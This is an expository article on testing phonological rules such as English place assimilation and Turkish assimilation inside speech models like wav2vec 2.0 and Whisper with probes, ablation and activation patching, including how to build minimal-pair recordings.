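# Ablation and activation patching as tests of linguistic rules in speech models

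## Speech models, sound rules and why a causal test is needed

Ablation and activation patching test which part of a neural network produces a given behaviour by changing activity inside the network and recording the effect on its output. In a speech model, they can test whether a particular part carries a phonological rule, which is a regular change in how speakers pronounce a sound, triggered by the surrounding sounds. Researchers developed both methods mainly on text-based language models. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) describes interpretability methods of this kind as underexplored in speech recognition, and very few experiments have applied them to a phonological rule. Much of the evidence therefore comes from text models, or from speech-model behaviours that are not rules.

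### A rule and its two forms

English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as something close to "cleam pan". The n in "clean" needs the tip of the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth, while the p in "pan" needs closed lips. In fluent speech, the n takes on the lip closure of the p and comes out as an m. Linguists call this "place assimilation". In English, it affects /t/, /d/ and /n/ before sounds made with the lips, such as [p], or with the back of the tongue, such as [k] (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024, *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*).

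The underlying form, written between slashes, is the sound that linguists take the word to contain, here /n/. The surface form, written in square brackets, is the sound that the speaker produces, here [m]. The [p] of "pan" is the triggering context. "Clean spoon" provides a non-triggering context, because [s] is a tongue-tip sound like /n/, so the /n/ does not change.

Breiss and Gauthier's *Do speech models use phonological features?* describes the usual view that speakers represent sounds as members of overlapping classes, such as labials ([p], [b], [m]) and nasals ([m], [n], and [ŋ], the final sound of "sing"). Unlike a memorised list of word pairs, a rule over classes predicts the pronunciation of two words that nobody has put together before. A network's training data may contain "clean pan" many times, so the network could have memorised that pair without learning the rule.

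One can also read a rule in either direction. *A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* describes finite-state transducers, simple abstract machines that linguists have used to implement phonological rules. A transducer takes two strings and checks whether they are valid counterparts. Going from underlying to surface form is straightforward, as when /n/ becomes [m] before [p]. The reverse is ambiguous because English also has words that end in /m/. Pouw and colleagues give the example "a quick ru[m] picks you up", where the speaker may mean "rum" or "run". When the change is complete, the consonant doesn't show which word was meant, so a listener has to use the context to recover the underlying sound, a process called compensation.

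### From waveform to layers

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, usually 16,000 for each second of sound, and a speech model begins by shortening it. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does this with seven convolutional layers, each sliding a small filter along the signal in steps of two or five positions. Together, these steps multiply to 320 samples, so a new frame starts about every 20 milliseconds. Each frame summarises a window of 25 milliseconds, and a second of speech yields 49 frames. A consonant of 80 milliseconds fills about four frames, and nothing marks where the [m] of "clea[m] pan" stops and the [p] begins.

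Each frame is now a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of Transformer layers, twelve in the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0. Each layer updates every frame with information from the others. A 25-millisecond window in the middle of the [m] contains little or nothing of the [p], so a part of the model that links the two sounds has to carry information between frames.

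The residual stream is the running vector that each frame carries from layer to layer. Every part of a layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the passage through one layer in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream entering the layer, and h″ is the stream leaving it. The formula omits some normalisation steps that rescale the vector. Because the contributions are summed, an experimenter can remove one and run the rest of the computation without it.

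Attn stands for attention, the joint output of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each frame, a head computes weights over all the frames, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the main route by which the identity of the [p] can reach the frames of the [m]. A search over heads alone would miss one other route in wav2vec 2.0, a convolution at the entrance to the Transformer that spans 128 frames and encodes relative position.

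The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each frame separately. It expands the frame's vector (from 768 to 3,072 numbers in the smaller wav2vec 2.0), applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size.

A neuron is a single number in one of these vectors. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, can isolate a property better. For example, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, studied self-supervised speech models across 96 languages and found directions that match phonological features. Subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] gives a voicing direction. Adding that direction to the vector for [p] gives [b], and scaling the direction varies the degree of voicing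 continuously.

A second paper from the same group, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), reports that a single frame's vector encodes the previous and next sounds as well as the current one, with perpendicular directions for the different positions. The frames of the [m] in "clea[m] pan" should therefore encode both conditions for the assimilation rule, that the current sound is nasal and the next is labial.

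### Encoders, recognisers and generators

Self-supervised encoders learn from audio without transcripts. During training, wav2vec 2.0 hides about half of the frames, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and has to identify the true content of each hidden frame among 100 distractors from the same recording. HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) has almost the same architecture but a different task. An algorithm first sorts frames into 100 clusters by their acoustics, and the model learns to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. In a second round, the algorithm computes 500 clusters from the model's own sixth layer. The hidden stretches are longer than most consonants, so the model has to use the surrounding speech to predict them. A regularity such as place assimilation would help with these predictions, which is one reason to look for sound rules in models trained without text.

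An encoder on its own outputs vectors, not text. The simplest recogniser, which turns speech into text, is an encoder with one extra layer, trained on transcribed speech (fine-tuning). For every frame, that layer gives a score to every character. Hsu and colleagues use 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no new character. Since most sounds cover several frames, the raw output contains repeats, such as *c c l – e e a – n n*, with a dash for the blank. Decoding merges neighbouring repeats and then drops the blanks, which leaves "clean". The training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), does not require anyone to mark which frame belongs to which letter. This design is convenient for testing a rule because the choice between *n* and *m* is made in a handful of frames, where an experimenter can compare the two scores.

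OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has no such place to look. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Its input is a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An encoder processes the spectrogram, and a decoder then produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on both the audio and the text so far.

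Language models that take audio rely even more on textual context. Qwen2-Audio feeds the output of Whisper's encoder into a general-purpose, seven-billion-parameter language model. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a likelier one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper made contextual errors in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Glazer and colleagues find that this bias already arises in the encoder, so the decoder is not its only source. A recogniser may therefore output the right word without having learned a sound rule.

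*Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes? (2021)* summarises work by the linguist Gašper Beguš, who trained generative adversarial networks on recordings of speech. In such a system, one network turns a list of numbers into audio, and a second learns to tell that audio from real recordings. Beguš found that some of the input numbers correspond to the presence or absence of [s] in the output and to the loudness of its hiss. This finding concerns a single sound rather than a rule, but in related work he identified variables that trigger reduplication, the copying of part of a word, which is closer to a rule.

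### Applying a rule and undoing it

A generator that has the assimilation rule should often produce an [m] for the underlying /n/ in "clean pan". A recogniser should undo this change by outputting the letter *n* when it receives the [m]. The same damage therefore shifts the two systems' outputs in opposite directions. A generator that has lost the rule produces more [n] sounds before [p], while a recogniser that can no longer compensate outputs more *m*'s, as in "cleam pan".

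Overapplying the rule also has different effects in generators and recognisers. A generator that overuses it produces "clea[m] spoon", which English listeners would find odd. A recogniser that compensates too freely transcribes a recording of "clea[m] spoon" as "clean spoon", even though no rule could have produced the [m]. That transcript contains only real words and matches what the speaker presumably meant, so an ordinary accuracy score would count the error as a success.

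Each kind of model also presents its own difficulty. Assimilation in English is frequent but optional, so a single [n] before [p] does not show whether a generator has learned the rule, and the experimenter has to compare rates over many utterances. The experimenter can set the underlying form directly in a text-to-speech system, but not in Beguš's networks, which take no text as input. With a recogniser, the experimenter controls the recording completely, but the output is spelling, and the model could correct "cleam" simply because it is not an English word.

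### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Researchers usually begin a search for linguistic knowledge inside a model by probing. They run many inputs through the model, store the activations at some layer, and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the inputs from those activations. The common linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. To probe for assimilation, one might collect frames of [m], some from words with underlying /n/ and others from words with underlying /m/, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the layer contains information that separates the two groups.

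Researchers have used probes to map, in some detail, what information each layer of a speech model carries. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common pattern, in which acoustic detail and the speaker's voice are easiest to read in early layers, and the identity of sounds and words in middle to late ones. In a purely self-supervised wav2vec 2.0, linguistic information falls sharply towards the last layers, but a version fine-tuned for speech recognition keeps it to the end. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (2025) finds the same contrast over 71 tasks.

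A probe's high accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. One remedy is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. De Heer Kloots and colleagues instead compare their speech models with a model trained on non-speech sounds.

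Even with these controls, the model's later layers may not use what the probe detects, because the experimenter trains the probe separately, after the model is finished. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues note, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. The second error is easy to make with assimilation, because an [m] that comes from /n/, as in "clean pan", always stands before a labial. Unless the /m/ words in the training set also stand before labials, the probe can score well by detecting the following [p], even if the activations contain no trace of an underlying /n/.

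Experiments on text models show that probes can read properties a model does not use, and that probe accuracy does not distinguish these from the properties it does use. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that removing a property that probes read accurately did not necessarily hurt performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues got a more encouraging result for subject-verb agreement. When they adjusted the activations in the direction their probe indicated, the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement.

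The clearest case in a speech model concerns an error rather than a linguistic rule. Whisper sometimes transcribes noise or silence as fluent text. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. A linear probe on the decoder separated the two groups perfectly from layer 10 to layer 28, yet Whisper produced confident transcriptions for both. The evidence is weaker because the probe read the activations at the final token, when the transcript was already complete. The distinction may have become readable too late to prevent the error, or the probe may have detected peculiarities of the invented text.

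To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A lesion, or ablation, removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activity to zero or its average. A boost, or stimulation, strengthens a component's activity beyond what the input produced. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input, such as a recording of "clea[m] pan", with its activity on another, such as "clea[m] spoon". The choice of intervention determines whether a result can provide evidence about necessity, sufficiency or neither.

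## Predicting what an intervention should do to a rule

Damage to almost any part of a network makes its output worse, so a lesion that spoils the model's output for "clean pan" is weak evidence of a phonological rule. The evidence is much stronger if the experimenter wrote down in advance which wrong form the model should produce, and the model produces it. Salhan and Voudouris propose taking such predictions from linguistics in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper for a 2025 NeurIPS workshop. They are responding in part to the criticism, developed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that researchers have too much freedom in matching a network's activity to a theory. Their paper makes predictions but reports no results.

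### Two Turkish words

In Turkish, *sen* means "you" and the ending *-de* means "at" or "on". The /n/ stays the same in [sende] because [n] and [d] are both tongue-tip sounds. Before [g], which speakers make with the back of the tongue, /n/ becomes [ŋ], so /sen+ge/ is pronounced [seŋge]. The word [seŋge] appears to be made up, which helps because a model is unlikely to have memorised it.

Salhan and Voudouris predict what should happen when an experimenter lesions or stimulates the feature that encodes this assimilation. After a lesion, /sen+ge/ should come out as [senge], which is under-application because the rule fails in a triggering context. Under stimulation, /sen+de/ should come out as [seŋde], which is over-application because [d] does not trigger the change to [ŋ]. A damaged model could mispronounce /sen+ge/ in many ways, but only [senge] would confirm the lesion prediction.

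The prediction for stimulation depends on how one states the rule. If the rule is n→ŋ/_g ("n becomes ŋ before g"), an overactive version also puts [ŋ] before other consonants and produces [seŋde]. If the rule instead makes the nasal copy the tongue position of the next consonant, an overactive version copies the position of /d/ and produces [sende], the same as without stimulation. Failure to find [seŋde] would therefore count against the first statement of the rule but not the second.

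The choice of underlying form matters as much. Phonology lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare set out rival analyses of the English prefix in "intangible", "impossible" and "incorrect". In one, speakers store every form of the prefix and where each may occur. In the others, they store a single form and derive the rest by rule, and each of these analyses has a different stored form. If a model stores /ɪn/, a lesion to the rule should yield "inpossible". If it stores /ɪm/, the lesion should leave "impossible" intact and yield "imtangible". An experimenter who looked only for "inpossible" would wrongly conclude that the second model had no rule.

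The other Turkish word is *kitap*, "book", which takes the same ending in the form [kitapta]. Salhan and Voudouris list two possible underlying forms, /kitap+da/ and /kitap+ta/, and predict that neither a lesion nor stimulation will change the output. Only the model's internal states could then show whether it encodes the rule. They name the rule as vowel harmony, which makes the vowel of the ending match the last vowel of the stem, so the ending is *-de* after a front vowel such as [e] and *-da* after a back vowel such as [a].

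For harmony, the prediction of no change makes sense because both underlying forms already contain the right vowel. The change in the example, from /d/ to [t], belongs to a different rule, which makes the consonant voiceless after a voiceless sound such as [p]. A lesion to that rule should turn /kitap+da/ into [kitapda], an audible difference. For the internal test, Salhan and Voudouris expect stimulation to change a specific internal variable if the model encodes harmony, and to change nothing in the hidden states if it does not. But stimulating one layer usually alters the activity of later layers whatever the model encodes. The experimenter would have to name the variable beforehand and show that an equally strong push in a random direction does not change it. It is simpler to choose an item in which harmony has to change the vowel. From an underlying /kitap+de/, a lesion to harmony should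 produce [kitapte].

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) shifted a text model's preference for this same Turkish ending. They found a direction that separates the vectors of stems with back vowels from those with front vowels. They then created artificial words by sampling vectors that resemble those of real stems, and varied each one only along that direction. As they moved a word from the front-vowel end to the back-vowel end, the model's preferred ending shifted from *-de* or *-te* to *-da* or *-ta*. The same method worked for English "a" and "an" in three text models. In another English experiment, they intervened at the point where the model chooses the article, which reversed roughly 84 to 90% of the choices at the best layers. Kim and Lee describe the behaviour as a rule-like generalisation and do not claim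 that the models apply a symbolic rule.

Changing the model's representation of the trigger should have a different effect from removing the rule. A model with a false trigger and a working rule should produce the ending that suits the false trigger, whereas the output of a model without the rule should no longer depend on the trigger. That model should either fall back on a single form or produce endings at random.

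### Two error rates and a count of everything else

Two rates turn these predictions into numbers:

under-application rate = triggering items in which the underlying sound stays unchanged ÷ all triggering items

over-application rate = non-triggering items in which the rule's change appears ÷ all non-triggering items

The following table gives invented figures for a speech generator that produces 100 phrases like "my clean pan" and 100 like "my clean spoon". The last column counts phrases with a mistake in any sound other than the /n/ of "clean".

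| Condition (invented figures) | Under-application | Over-application | Phrases with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 4 of 200 |
| Rule component lesioned | 80 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 6 of 200 |
| Rule component boosted | 4 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 7 of 200 |
| General damage | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

The intact model leaves the /n/ unchanged in ten triggering phrases because assimilation is optional in English. It treats the /n/ as the rule requires in 188 of the 200 phrases. Each altered model does so in 118, so a single accuracy score would not distinguish the altered models from one another.

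The under-application rate alone would not be enough either. At a rate of 50%, general damage could be mistaken for a partial lesion of the rule. The over-application rate makes that reading unlikely, since losing the rule should not make a model put [m] before [s]. The count of unrelated errors helps prevent a subtler mistake. If a lesion left the generator unable to produce [m] at all, under-application would rise to 100% and over-application would fall to zero, which would look like a perfect removal of the rule. But the model would also fail on the first sound of "my", and the last column would show 200 errors.

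A boost can mislead in a similar way if it merely makes [m] more likely everywhere, because over-application then rises just as it would for an overactive rule. The test set therefore needs phrases such as "cool spoon" that have no /n/ for the rule to change. An [m] in "cool" would suggest a general preference for the sound.

The experimenter also has to decide beforehand which errors count as unrelated. One component might serve the assimilation of /t/ and /d/ as well as /n/. If two rules share a component, lesioning it should increase under-application of both, and an experimenter who counted errors on the second rule as unrelated would mistake a selective effect for general damage. Muradoglu and Hulden (2023) trained text-based transformers on 29 phonological processes and also tested whether exposure to one rule helps a model infer a similar one.

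Clinicians draw the same distinction in people. English speakers release a puff of air after the [p] of "pit" but not after the [p] of "spit". Beguš's *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020) describes two patients of Buchwald and Miozzo with apraxia of speech, a speech production disorder, who both made errors on consonant clusters. One produced the stop after [s] with the long delay before voicing that belongs in "pit", which suggests damage to the sound pattern itself. The other kept the delay short, which suggests that the pattern was intact but the patient had trouble carrying out the movements. Beguš compares the first kind of error to the output of his own speech generator, which sometimes made the delay too long after [s] without any lesion. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) applies the clinical reasoning to a network that repeats words as sequences of sounds. It removes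 128 units, one at a time, and looks for errors like those of patients with localised brain damage.

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) found that promising ablations usually fail to meet three predictions at once. They studied grammar in text models, not sound. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features of which only a few are active at once, to find features that responded more to ungrammatical sentences than to grammatical ones. They then set those features to zero and tested the three predictions: ungrammatical sentences should become more probable than they do after removing the same number of random features, grammatical sentences should barely change in probability, and ungrammatical sentences should gain more probability than grammatical ones.

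For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, a small text model, the removal raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average, while removing random features lowered it by 0.02. It also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features had little to do with grammaticality in particular. With only the ungrammatical sentences, the features would have looked like a grammar-checking component. Across six models and 13 grammatical phenomena, only one phenomenon in one model met all three conditions. Hardy and Padó acknowledge that the method for choosing features may be partly to blame, but the result still shows that testing only on triggering items can overstate how specific features are to a rule.

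### Necessity and the senses of sufficiency

Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. But they test sufficiency by patching the component's activity into a run on another input, with the rest of the model still working. A component can pass that test without being able to produce the behaviour alone, so researchers who report sufficiency should state which intervention they used.

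A component is sufficient when boosted if the boost alone causes the change, such as turning "clean spoon" into "clea[m] spoon". Neuroscientists obtain comparable evidence with electrodes. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment in which stimulating cells in one area of the auditory cortex biased a monkey's decisions towards the sound frequency those cells were tuned to, while stimulating another area did not. In a network, a boost may push activity to levels that no speech recording would produce, so it can reveal an ability that the model never uses.

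A boost that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) reports that the direction representing a given sound changes systematically with the sound's position in the sequence. Boosting a direction calculated from word-final /n/ might therefore do little to an /n/ elsewhere, even in a model that has the rule.

A component is sufficient under patching if copying its activity from a run on "clean pan" into a run on "clean spoon" makes the model produce [m]. The copied activity is natural, but its combination with the rest of the run is not. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) applies two interventions at the same place in audio-language models. It studies the recognition of emotion and questions from tone of voice, a behaviour that is not a phonological rule. It first adds a direction, the difference between the average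 activity for two classes, such as happy and sad. It then replaces the activity with that from a matched recording. The patching result strengthens the paper's causal claim because it does not depend on an artificial average.

A successful patch may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the patching direction has two components. The first varies with the property of interest but does not affect the output. The second affects the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction passes a signal from the first component to the second, which changes the output even though the unmodified model never connects them.

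Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as being able to produce the behaviour when running alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) tests this directly in a model of proteins by setting every component to zero except a chosen group and checking whether the group reproduces the behaviour. This test is demanding for assimilation. An attention head that carries the information "the next consonant is a lip sound" might produce an [m] when boosted or patched in, because later layers act on that information, but it would produce nothing with those layers set to zero. A speech generator also needs many of its components to make any audible speech, so in practice the chosen group has to include some that have nothing to do with the rule.

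None of these results shows whether the component is necessary. For example, a generator might add up the contributions of two components and produce [m] when the total is above zero. In "clean pan", each contributes +1, for a total of +2. In "clean spoon", each contributes −0.5, for a total of −1, and the generator produces [n]. Copying one component's activity from "pan" into "spoon" raises the total to +0.5, which is enough for an [m], so each component is sufficient when patched in. Removing one component from "pan" leaves a total of +1, and the rule still applies, so neither is necessary. Removing both would bring the total to zero, and the generator would no longer produce [m].

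*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network and without further assumptions, the size of a component's patching effect does not limit the size of its ablation effect, or vice versa. The patching effect depends on βδ, where β is the component's weight in the decision and δ is the difference in its activity between the two inputs. The ablation effect depends on βα, where α is the component's activity on one input.

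An ablation therefore shows only whether a component is necessary given the rest of the model, and the rest may behave differently after the ablation. Other parts of the network can take over, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups in text models by measuring how much each component matters with the main circuit present and with it removed. Components that matter more once the circuit is removed are likely backups. So if a rule survives an ablation, the ablated component may still have been carrying the rule before it was removed.

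The opposite error is to credit a lesioned component with a function carried out elsewhere. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes the neuroscientist Grobstein's warning that damage in one place can change how a distant place works, so that circuitry capable of a function no longer shows it. A lesioned speech model might likewise stop assimilating because later layers receive activity unlike anything in training. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to word the conclusion. In its example, changing a text model's activity can show that the change affects refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the experimenter has found the refusal mechanism. The corresponding claim for a sound rule would be that removing this component by this method reduces assimilation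 in these phrases.

### Reversing the predictions for a recogniser

In a recogniser, under-application means leaving a changed sound as it is, and over-application means restoring a sound that never changed. In "the rum smells", the [m] comes before [s], where assimilation could not have produced it, so the speaker must have meant "rum". A recogniser that over-applies the rule may still write "run". Unlike the "clea[m] spoon" recording, this one would then produce a wrong word, which an ordinary accuracy score would catch.

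| Recording | Intact recogniser | Compensation lesioned | Compensation boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clea[m] pan" | clean pan | cleam pan | clean pan |
| "the ru[m] smells" | the rum smells | the rum smells | the run smells |

The table assumes that the model has only one way to recover the /n/. Pouw and colleagues distinguish two in human listeners: phonological compensation, which uses knowledge of the sound pattern, and lexical compensation, which uses knowledge of words. A recogniser that has lost only the first might still output "clean" using the second. The under-application rate would then stay low, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the lesion had missed its target.

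An ambiguous recording such as "a quick ru[m] picks you up" removes this help. Neither "run" nor "rum" is wrong there, so such recordings belong in neither error rate. For these recordings, a lesion should instead make the recogniser write "run" less often than before, and a boost should make it write "run" more often. The unrelated errors in a recogniser are mistakes elsewhere in the transcript, and they serve the same purpose as in a generator.

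### Rules that hide each other's triggers

A model that has learned a single rule often makes the same predictions as a model that has learned which sounds tend to occur together. Two interacting rules can distinguish the two models. Many Canadians pronounce the vowel of "write" with a higher starting point than the vowel of "ride", roughly [ʌɪ] rather than [aɪ], because the [t] that follows is voiceless. In "writer" and "rider", a second rule turns both /t/ and /d/ into [ɾ], a quick, voiced tap of the tongue. The consonants now sound alike, but the vowels still differ, because the raised vowel of "writer" depends on a voiceless /t/ that the listener no longer hears. Linguists call this kind of interaction opaque, because one rule hides the trigger of the other.

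A speech generator could arrive at its pronunciation of "writer" in several ways, and lesions should affect each differently.

| Intervention | Raising depends on the underlying /t/ | Raising depends on the pronounced consonant | The model stores the raised vowel with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [ʌɪ] + [ɾ] | [aɪ] + [ɾ] | [ʌɪ] + [ɾ] |
| Lesion to tapping | [ʌɪ] + [t] | [ʌɪ] + [t] | [ʌɪ] + [t] |
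| Lesion to raising | [aɪ] + [ɾ] | [aɪ] + [ɾ] | [ʌɪ] + [ɾ] |

If the intact model produces the raised vowel, its output already rules out the middle column. Lesioning the candidate component for raising then distinguishes between the other two. The lesion should make "writer" indistinguishable from "rider" if the model has the rule, and change nothing if it has stored the vowel. Storage is a serious possibility, because a learner could mistake an opaque interaction for a contrast between two separate sounds, as *Learning opacity in Stratal Maximum Entropy Grammar* (2017) mentions in modeling how people learn such interactions. But *Approaching explanatory adequacy using MDL* (2021) shows that a learner can recover the rules from pronunciations alone. Its program finds underlying forms, rules and their order, including opaque orders, by looking for the most compact description of a small set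 of surface forms. The program works with explicit symbols, so this does not show that a neural network would find the same solution.

If patching replaces the activity that encodes the voicing of the underlying /t/ in "writer" with the corresponding activity from "rider", the vowel should lower to [aɪ] while the tap stays the same. A component that responds only to the pronounced consonant could not produce this result, because that consonant is the same in both words.

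Interacting rules make a recogniser's task harder. *Parsing Using Linearly Ordered Phonological Rules* explains why, using a rule that removes voicing and a later rule that changes the context in which the first one applied. A program that works backwards from the surface form has to consider whether each rule applied, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of interacting rules. The paper's algorithm can still handle the rules found in natural languages. In "writer", the vowel is the main evidence for the underlying /t/. Ablating the component that uses this evidence should make a recogniser confuse "writer" with "rider". It should still distinguish "write" from "ride", because the final consonant is audible.

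Salhan and Voudouris hope that such interventions will reveal both the rules inside a model and their order. The "writer" pattern cannot reveal the order, because a network that used the underlying form once to make both changes at the same time would produce the same output, and respond to the lesions in the same way, as one that applied the rules in sequence.

Ablation can reveal the order of two rules when one creates the trigger for the other. In fast speech, "happen" can lose its second vowel, which puts the /n/ next to the [p], and the /n/ then assimilates to [m], giving "happm". Ablating the vowel-dropping rule should prevent both changes and give "happen", while ablating the assimilation rule should prevent only the consonant change and give "happn". Ablating the vowel-dropping rule would therefore raise the under-application rate for assimilation even though the assimilation component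 is undamaged, so the experimenter has to score the vowel and the consonant separately.

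## Building minimal pairs from recorded speech

Testing a rule requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the trigger. In text, an experimenter can replace one word and leave the rest unchanged, but two recordings never match that closely. A speaker who says "clea[m] pan" and then "clea[m] spoon" may say the second phrase faster, louder or at a different pitch. The lips and tongue also start moving towards the next sound before the current one is over (coarticulation). Any of these differences could change a recogniser's output, and an experimenter who copies activity from one recording to the other copies their effects along with the trigger's.

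### Keeping the voice the same

The simplest remedy is to use one speaker for both recordings. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* does this with a text-to-speech system. It synthesises 67,000 sentence pairs from a test of English grammar and 49,300 from a test of knowledge about everyday things, all in one voice. For example, "The hospital appreciates Claire" differs from the ungrammatical "The hospitals appreciates Claire" by a single [z]. The researchers also checked samples by ear, in case the system had corrected the ungrammatical sentences.

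They ran the recordings through 16 speech models, averaged each layer's vectors over the whole sentence, and trained linear probes to tell the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. With self-supervised encoders, the probes reached over 90% accuracy on sentence structure, 80 to 90% on word forms such as the plural, and about 60% on meaning, as in "A hammer is used for boiling".

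Models with random weights also scored above chance, particularly on sentence structure, so the audio must contain some cues to the answer. One pair contrasts "Even Suzanne has really joked around" with the ungrammatical "Even Suzanne has ever joked around". If other pairs in that task use the same two words, a probe can succeed by detecting the sound of "ever". The study corrects for this by multiplying the trained model's accuracy by 1 + (0.5 − u)/0.5, where u is the untrained model's accuracy. An accuracy of 0.90 stays at 0.90 if u is 0.50 and falls to 0.72 if u is 0.60. The correction lowers the score but does not identify which cue the probe used. A test of a rule about sounds is safer with a balanced list, in which each sound occurs equally often in the conditions being compared.

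The study also probed single frames within a second of the word that differs. For the self-supervised models, accuracy peaked 500 to 600 milliseconds before that word began. The researchers suggest that the models anticipate upcoming sounds, but note that these encoders also have access to later audio. The synthesiser could be another cause, because if it adjusts its timing or pitch to suit later words, the two recordings already differ before that word.

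A speech synthesizer may also introduce unintended assimilation, turning the /n/ of "clean pan" into [m], so the experimenter has to check every critical consonant in the audio. Results from only one voice may not hold for other speakers, so Pouw and colleagues repeated their behavioural experiments with a second speaker and report very similar results.

### Splicing and the traces of neighbouring sounds

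Splicing removes every difference between the two files before the join. The experimenter records "clea[m]" once and joins it to "pan" in one file and to "spoon" in the other. But the [m] still carries traces of the sound that followed it in the original recording. If it came from "clea[m] pan", those traces match the "pan" file but not the "spoon" file.

Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, measured how much such traces reveal. They studied how speech models restore missing sounds, not how they apply a phonological rule. In each test word, they replaced one consonant, such as the [m] of "taxonomy", with silence. A narrow gap covered only the consonant, while a wide gap also removed the edges of the neighbouring sounds, where most of the coarticulation lies. They then used probes to try to predict the missing consonant's place and manner of articulation and its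 voicing from the encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper.

In both models, all three properties were easier to read with the narrow gap. For place of articulation in wav2vec 2.0, deleting the consonant did no more harm than adding noise to it, as long as the neighbouring sounds were intact. Place is the property that assimilation changes, so traces in a spliced recording could easily affect the result.

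A fairer splice takes "clea[m]" from a separate recording where the next word begins with [h], which is made without the lips or the tip of the tongue. The [m] then favours neither "pan" nor "spoon", and both files contain the same kind of join. The unchanged control recordings need a join too, or the model could respond to the editing.

Careless editing can create a false trigger. Gessinger and colleagues replaced consonants with a wide silence and tested how probes on wav2vec 2.0 classified them. When the probes were wrong, they most often predicted a stop such as [p] or [t] (31% of errors). When noise filled the same gap, 74% of the errors were fricatives such as [s]. A stray silence after the [m] of "clea[m] spoon" could therefore resemble the beginning of a [p].

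### Graded sounds between two consonants

Resynthesis separates a recording into properties such as pitch and frequency content, changes some of them, and rebuilds the audio. It can produce a continuum, a series of small steps from one sound to another. The middle steps are useful because context can shift the interpretation of an ambiguous sound toward either end, but may have little effect on a clear [m].

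De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on wav2vec 2.0 in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*. English words can begin with [tr] and [sl] but not with [tl] or [sr]. This is a constraint on sound sequences rather than a phonological rule, since no underlying sound changes. They tested whether the model shares a bias that Massaro and Cohen had found in listeners, who tend to hear a sound between [l] and [r] as "r" after [t] and as "l" after [s].

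The text-to-speech system could not produce "tlih" and tended to spell out the letters, so the researchers synthesised "lizz" and "rizz", cut off the final [z], and attached a [t], [s] or [v] taken from "tizz", "sizz" and "vizz". They then morphed each l-syllable into its r-counterpart in 11 steps, in two voices. Massaro and Cohen's syllables ended in the vowel of "tree", which made some of them real words. The new syllables end in the vowel of "trip", which cannot end an English word.

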